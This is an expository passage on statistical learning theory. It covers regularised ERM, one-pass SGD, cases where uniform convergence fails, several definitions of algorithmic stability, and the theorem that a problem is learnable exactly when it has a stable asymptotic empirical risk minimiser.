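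In the harder version of the missing-coordinates problem, whose unique empirical minimiser is bad, the penalty keeps h[j] small on every missing coordinate j. Only the small added term pulls h[j] towards 1, and the penalty opposes it, so h[j] is at most 0.02 · 2⁻ʲ/λ, which is below 0.16 · 2⁻ʲ for λ = 0.126. Moving to the edge of the ball barely lowers the empirical risk, so even a very weak penalty outweighs the gain.

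The empirical risk of regularised ERM is at most λB²/2 above the minimum. Since λ tends to zero as m grows, regularised ERM is an AERM, though not an ERM for the original loss. An approximate solver is enough. Avetisyan and colleagues allow half of the total error ε for the penalty, a quarter for the solver and a quarter for the randomness of the sample. A solution within η of the lowest penalised empirical risk lies within √(2η/λ) of the exact minimiser, so η must be of order λε²/L². For ε = 0.1 and L = B = 1, η is about 0.00003, which ordinary numerical methods can reach. Avetisyan and colleagues also extend the method to some other norms by replacing ‖h‖²/2 with a different strongly convex function.

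### No uniform convergence, and no contradiction with Vapnik

One might suspect that the penalty works by restoring uniform convergence, but it does not. Take the original missing-coordinates loss with a penalty,

f(h; x, a) = ‖a * (h − x)‖ + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

in infinitely many dimensions, with x = 0 and a drawn by fair coin flips as before. Let j be a coordinate missing from the sample. For any t between 0 and 1,

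F_S(t·e_j) = λt²/2

F(t·e_j) = t/2 + λt²/2.

The two risks differ by t/2 however large the sample, so the gap is 1/2 at t = 1. Uniform convergence also fails among hypotheses close to the best one, which is all that many proofs in learning theory need. The best hypothesis is the origin, and at distance t from it there is always a hypothesis whose empirical risk is t/2 below its true risk. That gap is nearly all of the hypothesis's excess risk. ERM still succeeds on this problem, because λt²/2 is positive and the origin has empirical risk 0.

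This is compatible with Vapnik's Key Theorem, which makes one-sided uniform convergence necessary for the strict consistency of ERM. Strict consistency compares the lowest empirical and true risks among hypotheses with true risk at least c. Let λ = 1/2, c = 0.2 and t = 0.4. The hypothesis t·e_j has risk 0.24, so it is in this group. Its empirical risk is 0.04 for every sample size, while the lowest true risk in the group is 0.2. Strict consistency therefore fails along with one-sided uniform convergence, as the theorem requires, but ordinary consistency holds.

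Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this problem has no dominating hypothesis, so it is not one of the trivial problems Vapnik wanted to exclude. They set x = 0 only to simplify the calculation. In general x is random with an unknown distribution, and the best hypothesis depends on that distribution.

### Why a norm constraint does not do the same job

Textbooks often treat a penalty on ‖h‖ as a convenient substitute for a constraint ‖h‖ ≤ r. The usual guarantee for support vector machines and the lasso, two standard methods for linear prediction, relies on uniform convergence over the hypotheses of small norm. But in the missing-coordinates problem, uniform convergence fails on every ball ‖h‖ ≤ r with r > 0, because the hypothesis r·e_j has a gap of r/2.

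Minimising the empirical risk subject to ‖h‖ ≤ r doesn't work either, if one has to choose r without knowing the distribution. Consider two distributions, both with a drawn by coin flips:

- If x is always 0, a constrained ERM can return r·e_j for a missing coordinate j. Its risk is r/2 and the best risk is 0, so r has to tend to 0.
- If x is always e₁, the best hypothesis is e₁, with risk 0. No hypothesis of norm at most r has risk below (1 − r)/2, so r has to tend to 1.

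The best compromise is r = 1/2, which leaves an excess risk of 1/4 in both cases, however many examples there are.

A penalty with a single λ works in both cases. When x = 0, the penalised minimiser is the origin. When x = e₁, moving from the origin towards e₁ lowers the empirical risk by about 1/2 per unit of distance, because a[1] is 1 in about half of the examples. The penalty rises by at most λ per unit of distance, so with λ = 0.126 the minimiser is e₁. Moving along a missing coordinate does not lower the empirical risk, so any positive λ prevents the move. For each sample, some radius would give the same answer as the penalty, but that radius is 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = e₁, so it can only be chosen from the data.

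### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

SGD starts at h₁ = 0 and processes the examples in order. At step t it computes the gradient g_t of the loss f(·; z_t) at the current hypothesis h_t (or a subgradient, if the loss has a kink there) and moves to

h_{t+1} = Π(h_t − η·g_t),

where η is the step size and Π returns the nearest point of H. After m steps it outputs the average h̄ of h₁, …, h_m.

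The standard analysis first forgets that the examples are random. Let h be any fixed hypothesis. Projecting onto H cannot increase the distance to h, so

‖h_{t+1} − h‖² ≤ ‖h_t − h‖² − 2η⟨g_t, h_t − h⟩ + η²L².

By convexity, ⟨g_t, h_t − h⟩ is at least f(h_t; z_t) − f(h; z_t). Substituting this and adding up all m steps gives

Σ_t [ f(h_t; z_t) − f(h; z_t) ] ≤ B²/(2η) + ηL²m/2,

and the right-hand side equals LB√m for η = B/(L√m). The left-hand side is the regret: the total loss of the successive hypotheses, each on the next example, minus the total loss of h. The bound holds for every sequence of examples, even one that an adversary chooses. Martin Zinkevich proved a bound of this kind in 2003 for online learning, where the data arrive one at a time and need not be random.

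Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a bound on the risk. SGD computes h_t from z₁, …, z_{t−1} only, so z_t is a fresh instance for h_t, and the expected value of f(h_t; z_t) is the expected risk of h_t. Dividing the regret bound by m therefore shows that the average risk of h₁, …, h_m exceeds F(h) by at most LB/√m in expectation. Since F is convex, the risk of h̄ is no higher than this average, and

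E[ F(h̄) − F* ] ≤ LB/√m.

With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01. The proof only requires each h_t to be evaluated on one example that did not influence it, and never compares empirical and true risk over the whole class.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the stochastic approximation that Vapnik set aside. Sridharan presents the 2010 example as a case where SGD succeeds and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless saw SGD as related to regularised ERM. Shai Shalev-Shwartz had shown in 2007 that Zinkevich's algorithm approximately solves the dual of the penalised problem, one coordinate at a time, and he and his colleagues concluded that both methods rely on regularisation and stability.

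### Whether a regularised ERM is always enough

If SGD is only an implicit form of regularisation, some regularised ERM might learn every learnable problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left this question open in 2010. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) showed that SGD can succeed where every regularised ERM fails, though under weaker assumptions than those of stochastic convex optimisation.

They start from the fact that SGD needs only the risk F to be convex, not each individual loss. Because z_t is independent of h_t, the gradient g_t is on average a gradient of F at h_t, so the proof can use the convexity of F instead of the convexity of the losses. Regularised ERM works with the empirical risk, which need not be convex even if F is.

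Their example multiplies the missing-coordinates loss by a random sign y:

f(h; x, a, y) = y · ‖a * (h − x)‖.

Let x always be e₁, let fair coin flips decide a, and let y be +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The signs partly cancel, so F(h) is 0.2 times the expected value of ‖a * (h − e₁)‖. F is convex and at least 0.1·‖h − e₁‖, so any hypothesis with low F(h) is close to e₁.

If d exceeds 2^m, then with constant probability some coordinate j is missing from every example with y = +1 and present in every example with y = −1. Starting at e₁ and moving a distance t along this coordinate lowers the empirical risk by about 0.4·t but raises the true risk by 0.1·t. A squared-norm penalty prevents this move only if λ is at least some constant. But moving from the origin towards e₁ lowers the empirical risk by only about 0.1 per unit of distance, so a penalty that strong also keeps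 the minimiser away from e₁. In the earlier comparison, moving along a bad coordinate did not lower the empirical risk, whereas here it lowers it about four times as fast as moving towards e₁ does.

Kale and colleagues extend the argument to every regulariser R that does not depend on the data, even if its weight λ does. For each such R there is a problem on which the regularised ERM has constant excess risk and SGD achieves 1/√m. Some restriction on R is necessary, because if R could depend on the sample in any way, one could give it a sharp minimum at the output of any algorithm, and every algorithm would be a regularised ERM.

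Another of their examples counts against Vapnik's view that repeated passes amount to ERM or regularisation, at least when the penalty is fixed in advance. In this example, a variant of SGD makes k passes over half of the sample and uses the other half to choose among the results. The variant's excess risk is of order 1/√(mk), whereas a single pass cannot achieve a better rate than 1/√m with any step size, and the regularised ERM does not learn at all. The example is artificial. Every instance has k independent parts, and an auxiliary variable that grows with each step determines which part affects the gradient, so each pass in effect uses new data.

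None of this settles the question of 2010. If every loss is convex, regularised ERM with the squared norm achieves the best possible rate, as Kale and colleagues note. Their first problem is learnable only under distributions that make F convex, whereas learnability in the General Learning Setting requires one rate for all distributions. They also construct a problem that meets this requirement, but prove only a difference in speed for it. In one version, SGD has excess risk of order m^(−1/8) in the worst case, which no rule can improve on, and of order m^(−1/2) whenever F is convex. For each regulariser, there is a distribution with convex F on which regularised ERM does no better than order m^(−1/4). This lower bound tends to zero, so some regularised ERM may still be enough for every learnable problem.

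### Linear prediction with many outputs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also asked whether any well-known machine learning application is learnable without uniform convergence. Linear predictors with a single output are not an example, because they have uniform convergence in any dimension when their norms are bounded and the loss is Lipschitz. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, found that uniform convergence can fail for linear predictors with many outputs.

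Such a predictor multiplies the input x by a matrix W. In multiclass classification, for example, Wx can hold one score for each class. The loss is a convex, L-Lipschitz function of Wx, inputs have norm at most 1, and W may be any matrix within distance B of a fixed reference matrix W₀. Distance is measured in the Frobenius norm, which treats a matrix as one long vector of entries, and in practice W₀ would be the starting point of training. The loss on each example is therefore convex and Lipschitz in W, so SGD learns the problem with excess risk LB/√m, regardless of the input and output dimensions.

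Magen and Shamir show that for a suitable non-zero W₀ and a suitable convex loss, the resulting class of loss functions can shatter any number of points at a fixed scale, up to 1/4. Each shattered input xᵢ selects two columns of the matrix W. One comes from W₀ and encodes the index i. The other is the same for all inputs, and the learner can set it to encode a list of high and low values, one for each point. The output Wxᵢ therefore contains both i and the list, and the loss function looks up entry i.

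Uniform convergence then fails for the same reason as it does when the VC dimension is infinite. On 2m shattered points, some W has low loss on every point in the sample and high loss on all the others. In regression, such shattering would make learning impossible, because the labels could follow any of the patterns. Here the shattered functions are the losses, and the learner only has to make their average small.

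Their construction uses a separate output for every possible list, so 2^m outputs for m points. It therefore shows only that ERM may need about log k examples when there are k outputs. In *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, Schliserman and Koren (2024) raised this lower bound to k/ε², up to logarithmic factors, by encoding the lists with nearly perpendicular vectors, as in Feldman's construction. This matches a known upper bound. With 10,000 outputs and ε = 0.05, k/ε² is 4 million, compared with 400 for SGD, ignoring constants. The lower bound shows only that some minimiser of the empirical risk is bad.

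They also prove that these prediction problems are as rich as stochastic convex optimisation. One can convert any convex problem in d dimensions into a prediction problem with d + 2 outputs. Two of the outputs identify an example zᵢ, the other d hold the hypothesis h, and the loss function evaluates f(h; zᵢ). A solution of the prediction problem with excess risk ε yields a solution of the original with excess risk at most 2ε + 10/√m. This partly answers the objection that stochastic convex optimisation has nothing to do with prediction.

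Magen and Shamir's class of predictors is more natural than the earlier constructions, as they suggest, but the loss functions in both papers are made for the purpose. The usual multiclass losses change by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in any single score. For losses with this property, Schliserman and Koren cite upper bounds that grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of outputs. Uniform convergence can then fail only if k is exponential in the sample size, so the well-known application that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for is still missing.

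### Convex losses without a common Lipschitz constant

Both methods in this section assume a bounded domain and one Lipschitz constant for all losses. In *Distribution Free M-Estimation*, Areces and Duchi (2026) ask when a convex problem in finitely many dimensions is learnable without these assumptions or a bounded loss. Statisticians use "M-estimation" to mean estimating a parameter by minimising an average loss.

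For a closed and bounded domain, their answer is a weaker Lipschitz condition, which requires all the losses to share a Lipschitz constant on each closed set in the domain's interior. This constant may grow without limit as the sets approach the boundary. If the condition holds, SGD on slowly growing subsets of the domain learns the problem. Otherwise, no rule learns it, except in degenerate cases where one can rule out part of the domain before seeing any data.

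The log loss for estimating a coin's probability θ of heads is −log θ for heads and −log(1 − θ) for tails. It satisfies the condition on the interval from 0 to 1, even though its slopes are infinite at the ends. Convex losses with values between 0 and 1 also satisfy the condition, because a steep slope well inside the domain would push the loss above 1 before the boundary. These losses include Feldman's bounded losses on a disc, for which ERM can fail.

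The squared loss ½(θ − z)² on the same interval violates the condition if z can be any real number. Suppose z is always 1, so that θ = 1 is best. Now change the distribution so that z equals −2m with probability 1/m and 1 otherwise. The mean of z falls to about −1, and the best θ becomes 0. But with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 0.37, a sample of m examples contains only 1s, and a rule must then return the same θ for both distributions. The proof for general losses also uses one instance with a very steep loss that the sample may miss.

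On an unbounded domain, learnability also requires that, for each ε, a single bounded region contain a hypothesis within ε of the best for every distribution. The absolute loss |θ − z| on the whole real line, which is minimised by the median, does not meet this condition. If half of the probability lies at each of two points, shifting an amount of order 1/m from one to the other moves the median across the whole distance between them. A learner cannot reliably detect so small a shift from the sample, and the resulting excess risk grows in proportion to the distance, which can be arbitrarily large. This loss is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, so a global Lipschitz constant is not sufficient for learnability, and the log loss shows that it isn't necessary.

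Because the condition is so general, no single rate of convergence holds for every problem that satisfies it. For any rate, however slow, Areces and Duchi construct convex losses that satisfy the condition but that no rule can learn faster, even on the interval from 0 to 1 with only two possible instances.

On bounded domains, Areces and Duchi's condition is equivalent to uniform convergence on closed sets in the interior, after subtracting from each loss its own lowest value. A version of the classical criterion therefore still applies to convex problems in finitely many dimensions. It does not extend to infinitely many dimensions, where Areces and Duchi give examples that are learnable but violate the natural analogues of their condition, and they have no complete characterisation for that case.

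## What it means for a learning rule to be stable

A learning rule is stable if replacing a single training example hardly changes its output. The guarantee for regularised ERM rests on this property. Uniform convergence is a property of a hypothesis class and its loss, but stability is a property of the rule, so two rules that choose from the same class can differ in stability. In the missing-coordinates problem, for example, regularised ERM is stable and plain ERM is not.

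The phrase "hardly changes" leaves several choices open. One can replace an example or remove it, measure the change in loss on that example or on any instance, and require the change to be small for every sample or only on average. Researchers have combined these choices in many ways, and the resulting definitions are often not equivalent.

### From nearest neighbours to empirical risk minimisation

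The idea of stability is older than learning theory. In 1902, Jacques Hadamard recognised that an inverse problem, in which one infers a cause from measurements, is well posed only if small changes in the data lead to small changes in the solution. Andrey Tikhonov and others later introduced regularisation to make unstable problems stable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the idea of stability in learning theory back at least to a 1978 paper by Rogers and Wagner on the k-nearest-neighbour rule. This rule labels a point by a vote among the k training points closest to it, so removing one example affects only the points that had it among their k nearest. Rogers and Wagner noted that this low sensitivity limits the variance of the leave-one-out estimate, which tests the rule on each example after training it on all the others. They used this to derive bounds on the error. Uniform convergence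 can't provide such bounds here, because the rule can produce functions of unlimited complexity.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) made stability a general tool in *Stability and Generalization*. They called a learning rule uniformly stable if removing any example from any sample changes the loss on any instance by at most a small amount. They showed that uniform stability implies generalisation and that many regularised methods have it, including several kinds of support vector machine. Because most ERMs are not uniformly stable, Kutin and Niyogi examined at least ten weaker notions in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013, first appeared in 2002). They proved that one of these notions is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent in realisable binary classification.

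Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 2006, removed the assumption of realisability. They proved that ERM is universally consistent exactly when it is stable in a leave-one-out sense. The proof that stability is necessary has four steps:

1. If ERM is universally consistent, then uniform convergence holds.
2. The hypothesis that ERM returns without the example zᵢ therefore has a true risk close to its empirical risk on the full sample.
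3. That empirical risk is close to the minimum, because a single example has a weight of only 1/m.
4. The left-out example is a fresh instance for this hypothesis, so its expected loss there equals its expected true risk. On average, then, the loss on zᵢ is nearly the same whether or not zᵢ was in the sample.

The last three steps hold in general, but step 1 holds for classification and regression and fails in the General Learning Setting, where ERM learns the penalised missing-coordinates problem without uniform convergence. Mukherjee and colleagues' proof that stability is necessary therefore covers only settings where uniform convergence already determined which problems are learnable. To extend this result to general problems, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues needed a proof that avoids uniform convergence.

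### Replacing one example

Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with zᵢ replaced by another instance zᵢ′. As in the first section, B is the bound on the loss, and every rate ε(m) tends to zero as m grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three definitions of stability, given here from weakest to strongest.

A rule A has *average replace-one stability* under a distribution D if

|(1/m) Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ′) − f(A(S); zᵢ′) ]| ≤ ε(m),

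where all the instances zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from D. The loss is always measured on the instance that enters the sample. The definition averages over samples, replacements and positions i, and it takes the absolute value only at the end, so increases and decreases can cancel.

A rule has *uniform replace-one stability* if

(1/m) Σᵢ |f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) − f(A(S); z′)| ≤ ε(m)

for every sample S, all replacements z₁′, …, z_m′ and every instance z′. The only average left is the one over positions, and no distribution appears.

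A rule has *strongly uniform replace-one stability* if

|f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) − f(A(S); z′)| ≤ ε(m)

for every S, i, zᵢ′ and z′. Nothing is averaged here. This is close to the uniform stability of Bousquet and Elisseeff, with replacement in place of removal.

Regularised ERM satisfies the strongest definition, because the bound 4L²/(λm) from the previous section holds for every sample and every instance. With L = 1, m = 10,000 and λ = 0.126, the bound is about 0.003.

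Predicting a random bit shows how the two uniform versions differ. Instances and hypotheses are both 0 or 1, and the loss is |h − z|. Suppose a rule returns the first example and ignores the rest. Replacing the first example can change the loss by 1, so the rule isn't strongly uniformly stable. But replacing any other example has no effect, so the average over the m positions is at most 1/m and the rule is uniformly stable. Stability alone does not make a rule learn, however. If the bits are flips of a biased coin, this rule does worse on average than always guessing the more frequent bit, and a larger sample does not help.

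### The swap identity

Average replace-one stability looks like an arbitrary choice among the possible averages, but it measures exactly how far the empirical risk is from the true risk in expectation. The proof only renames variables. Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, we can swap them without changing any expected value:

E[ f(A(S); zᵢ) ] = E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ′) ].

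Both sides are the expected loss on the training example in position i. Averaged over i, the left-hand side is the expected empirical risk of A(S). On the other hand, zᵢ′ is a fresh instance for A(S), so E[ f(A(S); zᵢ′) ] is the expected true risk. Subtracting gives

E[ F_S(A(S)) − F(A(S)) ] = (1/m) Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ′) − f(A(S); zᵢ′) ].

The definition bounds the absolute value of the right-hand side, so a rule has average replace-one stability with rate ε(m) exactly when its expected empirical risk is within ε(m) of its expected true risk. This equivalence holds for every rule and every bounded loss. The proof for strongly convex losses in the previous section used the same swap.

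Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2004), in *On Stability and Concentration of Measure*, derived an earlier form of the identity for rules that ignore the order of the examples. They pointed out that the condition is necessary for any rule to generalise and that it is also sufficient for an ERM.

For other rules it is not sufficient, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the objects are random points between 0 and 1 and the true label is always 1. If the first object is below 1/2, a rule returns a classifier that is right on the training objects and wrong everywhere else. Otherwise it returns one that is wrong on the training objects and right everywhere else. The gap between empirical and true risk is always 1 in size but is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its expected value is 0. The rule has perfect average stability under this distribution but never generalises.

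An AERM's empirical risk is close to the minimum and hence, on a large sample, not much above F*, while its true risk is at least F*. The empirical risk can therefore be far below the true risk but hardly ever far above it. Since large gaps in opposite directions can't cancel in the average, a small average gap means that the gap is small on most samples. So an AERM with average replace-one stability generalises.

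### Removing one example

Now let S∖i be the sample without zᵢ, which has m − 1 examples. The leave-one-out definitions all concern the loss on the removed example, and how much higher it is when the rule has not seen that example:

Δᵢ = f(A(S∖i); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ).

From the strongest to the weakest, they are:

- *Uniform leave-one-out stability*: |Δᵢ| ≤ ε(m) for every sample and every i, with no averaging.
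- *All-i leave-one-out stability*: E|Δᵢ| ≤ ε(m) for every i, which averages over samples only.
- *Leave-one-out stability*: (1/m) Σᵢ E|Δᵢ| ≤ ε(m), which averages over samples and positions.
- *On-average leave-one-out stability*: |(1/m) Σᵢ E[Δᵢ]| ≤ ε(m), which averages over both and lets positive and negative changes cancel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by example that each condition is strictly weaker than the one before. The second and third differ only for rules that depend on the order of the examples. Suppose an instance is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if the hypothesis equals the instance and 0 otherwise, so the aim is to pick a number that rarely occurs. One rule returns z₁ if that value occurs only once in the sample, and otherwise returns 2, which never occurs. Under a continuous distribution, removing z₁ always lowers the loss on z₁ from 1 to 0, while removing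 any other example does not change the loss on that example. The average change over positions is 1/m, so the rule is leave-one-out stable, but all-i stability fails at i = 1.

### Majority votes and parity

The gap between the first two conditions is more important, because it rules out uniform leave-one-out stability as a condition for learnability. Kutin and Niyogi's example again uses the random-bit problem, where an ERM is a majority vote, which is universally consistent.

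Suppose the majority vote returns 0 on a tie. With 100 examples, removing one changes the result only if the sample contains exactly fifty 0s and fifty 1s and the removed example is a 0. For fair coin flips, the probability of an exact tie is about 0.08, so the average of |Δᵢ| is about 0.04. With 10,000 examples, the average is about 0.004. The majority vote is therefore all-i leave-one-out stable, with a rate of order 1/√m.

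The swap identity gives the same figure for replacement. On average, the more frequent bit occurs about 54 times in 100 fair flips, so the vote has an expected empirical risk of 0.46 and a true risk of 0.5.

Uniform leave-one-out stability does not allow even these rare exceptions. The loss is always 0 or 1, so once ε(m) is below 1, removing an example may not change the output. Any two large samples can be joined into one, and we can reduce the joint sample to either original by removing examples one at a time. The output never changes along the way, so the rule must return the same hypothesis on both originals. Only rules that are constant on all large samples satisfy the definition, and a constant rule does not learn which bit is more frequent.

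Strongly uniform replace-one stability has the same defect for deterministic rules, since successive replacements can turn any sample into any other of the same size. Rules that choose their hypothesis at random avoid the problem, as a later section explains. Uniform replace-one stability is weaker and avoids this defect even for deterministic rules. For example, a majority vote among the first √m examples satisfies it with rate 1/√m, because replacing any other example has no effect, and this vote still learns.

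A rule can be stable in these averaged senses and still return different hypotheses on two independent samples. Rakhlin and colleagues give the example of a majority vote on fair coin flips, which returns 0 about half the time and 1 about half the time, however large the sample. Replicability, a stronger property discussed later, excludes this behaviour.

Changing how the majority vote handles close results separates the last two leave-one-out conditions. In the version by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the rule returns the majority label only if the fraction of 1s differs from 1/2 by more than √(log 4/(2m)). Otherwise it returns the parity of the sample, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if even. With 100 examples, the rule returns the parity when 42 to 58 of them are 1s.

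This rule is universally consistent. It uses parity only when both hypotheses fit the sample almost equally well, so its excess empirical risk on m examples is at most √((2 log 4)/m), or 0.17 for 100 examples. This makes it an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser (AERM). Uniform convergence holds with only two hypotheses, so every AERM learns.

But the rule is not leave-one-out stable. For fair coin flips, parity determines the rule's output about 90% of the time. In those cases, removing a 1 reverses the parity and changes the loss on the removed example by 1. About half of the examples are 1s, so the average of |Δᵢ| stays near 0.45 for all large samples. The loss increases about as often as it decreases, so the rule is still on-average leave-one-out stable.

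The example separates rules that minimise the empirical risk almost exactly from rules that do so only approximately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as a difference between the General Learning Setting and classification, where they say such an AERM would have to be leave-one-out stable, but the random-bit problem is itself binary classification, with a single object and two constant classifiers. The theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues does not apply because it requires the excess empirical risk to fall faster than 1/m, and the parity rule's falls only like 1/√m.

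### Leave-one-out stability of exact ERMs

For exact ERMs there is a clean equivalence in the general setting. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, a conference paper from 2009, proved that the following three properties of an ERM are equivalent, each required at one rate for all distributions:

- leave-one-out stability,
- consistency,
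- generalisation.

The proof first shows that Δᵢ is never negative. Let ĥ be the output of the ERM on S and ĥ∖i its output on S∖i. On the m − 1 remaining examples, ĥ∖i does at least as well as ĥ. If it also had a lower loss on zᵢ, it would have a lower total loss than ĥ on S, which is impossible because ĥ is a minimiser. Since no Δᵢ is negative, the differences cannot cancel when averaged, so leave-one-out stability coincides with the on-average version.

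The average of Δᵢ is easy to interpret. Since zᵢ is a fresh instance for ĥ∖i, the expected loss of ĥ∖i on zᵢ is the expected risk of the ERM on m − 1 examples. The average loss of ĥ on the training examples is its empirical risk. Therefore

(1/m) Σᵢ E[Δᵢ] = E[risk of the ERM on m − 1 examples] − E[lowest empirical risk on m examples].

Going from m − 1 to m examples changes the expected lowest empirical risk by at most 2B/m, so the right-hand side is within 2B/m of the expected gap between the true and empirical risks of the ERM on m − 1 examples. The ERM is therefore leave-one-out stable exactly when this gap tends to zero. Every ERM is an AERM, and an AERM generalises exactly when its expected gap tends to zero.

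An ERM that generalises is also consistent. Its empirical risk is on average no higher than F*, so if its true risk is close to its empirical risk, its true risk can't be far above F*. The converse is harder to prove because consistency only means that the ERM's true risk approaches F*, and the proof must show that its empirical risk does too. That result follows from a lemma about all learnable problems, which is also the central step in the proof of the main theorem.

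The formula shows how unstable ERM is on the missing-coordinates problem with a unique minimiser. ERM's output has risk at least 0.5 for every sample size, while the lowest empirical risk is at most 0.01, the value at the origin. The average of Δᵢ is therefore at least 0.49, however large the sample.

### Why removal and replacement are not interchangeable

Neither of the two kinds of stability implies the other, even though a replacement amounts to one removal followed by one insertion. Two artificial classifiers from Mukherjee and colleagues show why. In both cases the labels are 1 and −1, the true label is always 1, and no object occurs twice.

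When the sample size m is even, the first classifier is right on the training objects and wrong on all others. When m is odd, it does the opposite. Removing an example takes its object out of the training set and also switches m between even and odd. These two changes cancel on that object, so Δᵢ is always 0. The rule is therefore perfectly stable under the leave-one-out definitions, yet its empirical and true risks always differ by 1. Replacing an example instead reveals the problem, because m stays fixed and the loss on an object changes by 1 when it enters the sample.

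The other classifier predicts 1 for every object if m is even and −1 for every object if m is odd. It generalises, and replacing an example never changes its output, but removing an example changes every prediction.

The first classifier is also a counterexample to Bousquet and Elisseeff's published theorem that all-i leave-one-out stability implies generalisation. Their proof split the replacement of zᵢ with zᵢ′ into a removal and an insertion, and measured the loss on zᵢ throughout. Mukherjee and colleagues pointed out that leave-one-out stability bounds how much the removal changes that loss, but not how much the insertion does.

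For AERMs, at least the two weakest versions, average replace-one stability and on-average leave-one-out stability, are equivalent. The empirical risk of an AERM is close to the minimum at both sample sizes, and the minimum hardly changes between them, so the rule cannot alternate as the classifiers above do. The two stability rates differ by at most 2ε_erm(m − 1) + 2B/m, where ε_erm is the rate of the AERM.

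The stronger versions lead to different theorems. The proof for exact ERMs depends on removing an example, because the loss on that example cannot then fall. If another example replaces it, the new minimiser may have a lower loss on the old example, so the change in loss no longer has a fixed sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could guarantee only average replace-one stability for a consistent ERM, and they did not know whether a stronger form holds.

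Replace-one stability works better than leave-one-out stability for showing that a learnable problem has a stable AERM. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could prove this with on-average leave-one-out stability, the weakest of the four conditions. With replacement, they proved that there is an AERM with uniform replace-one stability, which holds for every sample. They put that result in an appendix to the conference paper and based the 2010 theory on replacement.

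## The theorem: learnable exactly when a stable near-minimiser exists

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2010 that a problem in the General Learning Setting is learnable if and only if it has a learning rule with two properties:

- The rule has uniform replace-one stability. For every sample, replacing one example changes the loss on any instance only a little, on average over the m positions.
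- The rule is an AERM at one rate for all distributions.

The theorem includes problems on which every ERM fails. On the missing-coordinates problem, for instance, regularised ERM has both properties.

The theorem also gives rates. If a rule is stable with rate ε_stable(m) and an AERM with rate ε_erm(m), its expected excess risk is at most the sum of the two. Conversely, if some rule learns the problem with rate ε_cons(m), then there is a rule with

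ε_stable(m) = 2B/√m

ε_erm(m) = 3·ε_cons(m^(1/4)) + 8B/√m,

where B is the bound on the loss.

### Why a stable AERM learns

This direction is short. Uniform replace-one stability implies average replace-one stability. By the swap identity, the expected risk of A(S) therefore exceeds its expected empirical risk by at most ε_stable(m), and

E[ F(A(S)) ] ≤ E[ F_S(A(S)) ] + ε_stable(m)

≤ E[ inf_{h∈H} F_S(h) ] + ε_erm(m) + ε_stable(m)

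≤ F* + ε_erm(m) + ε_stable(m).

The second step holds because A is an AERM, and the third because the lowest empirical risk is on average no higher than F*, as in the proof for strongly convex losses.

The argument works for each distribution separately, and Mukherjee et al. and Rakhlin et al. had already published close variants of it. The converse is harder, partly because it can fail for a single distribution. If all hypotheses have the same risk under a distribution D, every rule is consistent under D, however unstable it is. The proof therefore has to use the learner's success under all distributions.

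### The lowest empirical risk estimates F*

On the missing-coordinates problem with a unique minimiser, the lowest empirical risk is almost exactly 0.01, which is also the lowest possible true risk, but the hypothesis that attains this empirical risk has a high true risk.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the same is true of every learnable problem. If some rule A learns the problem with rate ε_cons, then under every distribution

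E| inf_{h∈H} F_S(h) − F* | ≤ 2·ε_cons(k) + 2B/√m + 2Bk²/m

for any k between 2 and m/2. They call this the main converse lemma. To prove it, they run A on a small random part of the sample. Draw k positions between 1 and m, independently and with equal probabilities, and let S′ consist of the examples in those positions.

1. *S′ is a sample from D.* If no position repeats, S′ consists of k independent draws from D. The risk of A(S′) is then within ε_cons(k) of F* in expectation.
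2. *S′ is also a sample from S.* Once S is fixed, S′ consists of k independent draws from the uniform distribution on the m examples in S. Under that distribution, the risk of a hypothesis h is its average loss on S, which is F_S(h). Since A has the same rate under every distribution, F_S(A(S′)) is within ε_cons(k) of the lowest empirical risk in expectation.
3. *The true and empirical risks of A(S′) are close.* The m − k examples that A did not receive are fresh instances for A(S′). Its average loss on them is within B/√(m − k) of its true risk in expectation, and including the other k examples changes the average by at most 2Bk/m.

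Hence F* is close to the true risk of A(S′), which is close to the empirical risk of A(S′) on S, which is close to the lowest empirical risk. If a position repeats, which happens with probability at most k²/(2m), F* and the lowest empirical risk still differ by at most 2B. Adding the errors gives the bound, which becomes 2·ε_cons(m^(1/4)) + 4B/√m when k = m^(1/4).

The second step requires learnability to mean one rate for all distributions, because the uniform distribution on S changes with the sample. It also requires A to be proper, because a hypothesis outside H could have an empirical risk below the minimum over H.

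The lemma supplies the step missing from the previous section's equivalence for exact ERMs. If an ERM is universally consistent, its true risk approaches F*. By the lemma, its empirical risk does too, so the ERM generalises. More generally, average replace-one stability, consistency and generalisation are equivalent for any universal AERM, provided each holds at one rate for all distributions.

### Turning any learner into a stable one

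Suppose A learns the problem. Let A′ be the rule that runs A on the first √m examples and ignores the others. (For simplicity, let √m be a whole number.)

- *A′ is stable.* Replacing an ignored example has no effect. Replacing one of the first √m examples changes the loss on any instance by at most 2B. The average over all m positions is therefore at most 2B/√m.
- *A′ is consistent.* Its excess risk is that of A on √m examples, so it is at most ε_cons(√m).
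- *A′ generalises.* Nearly all of the sample is fresh for the hypothesis it returns, and its empirical and true risks differ by at most 3B/√m in expectation.

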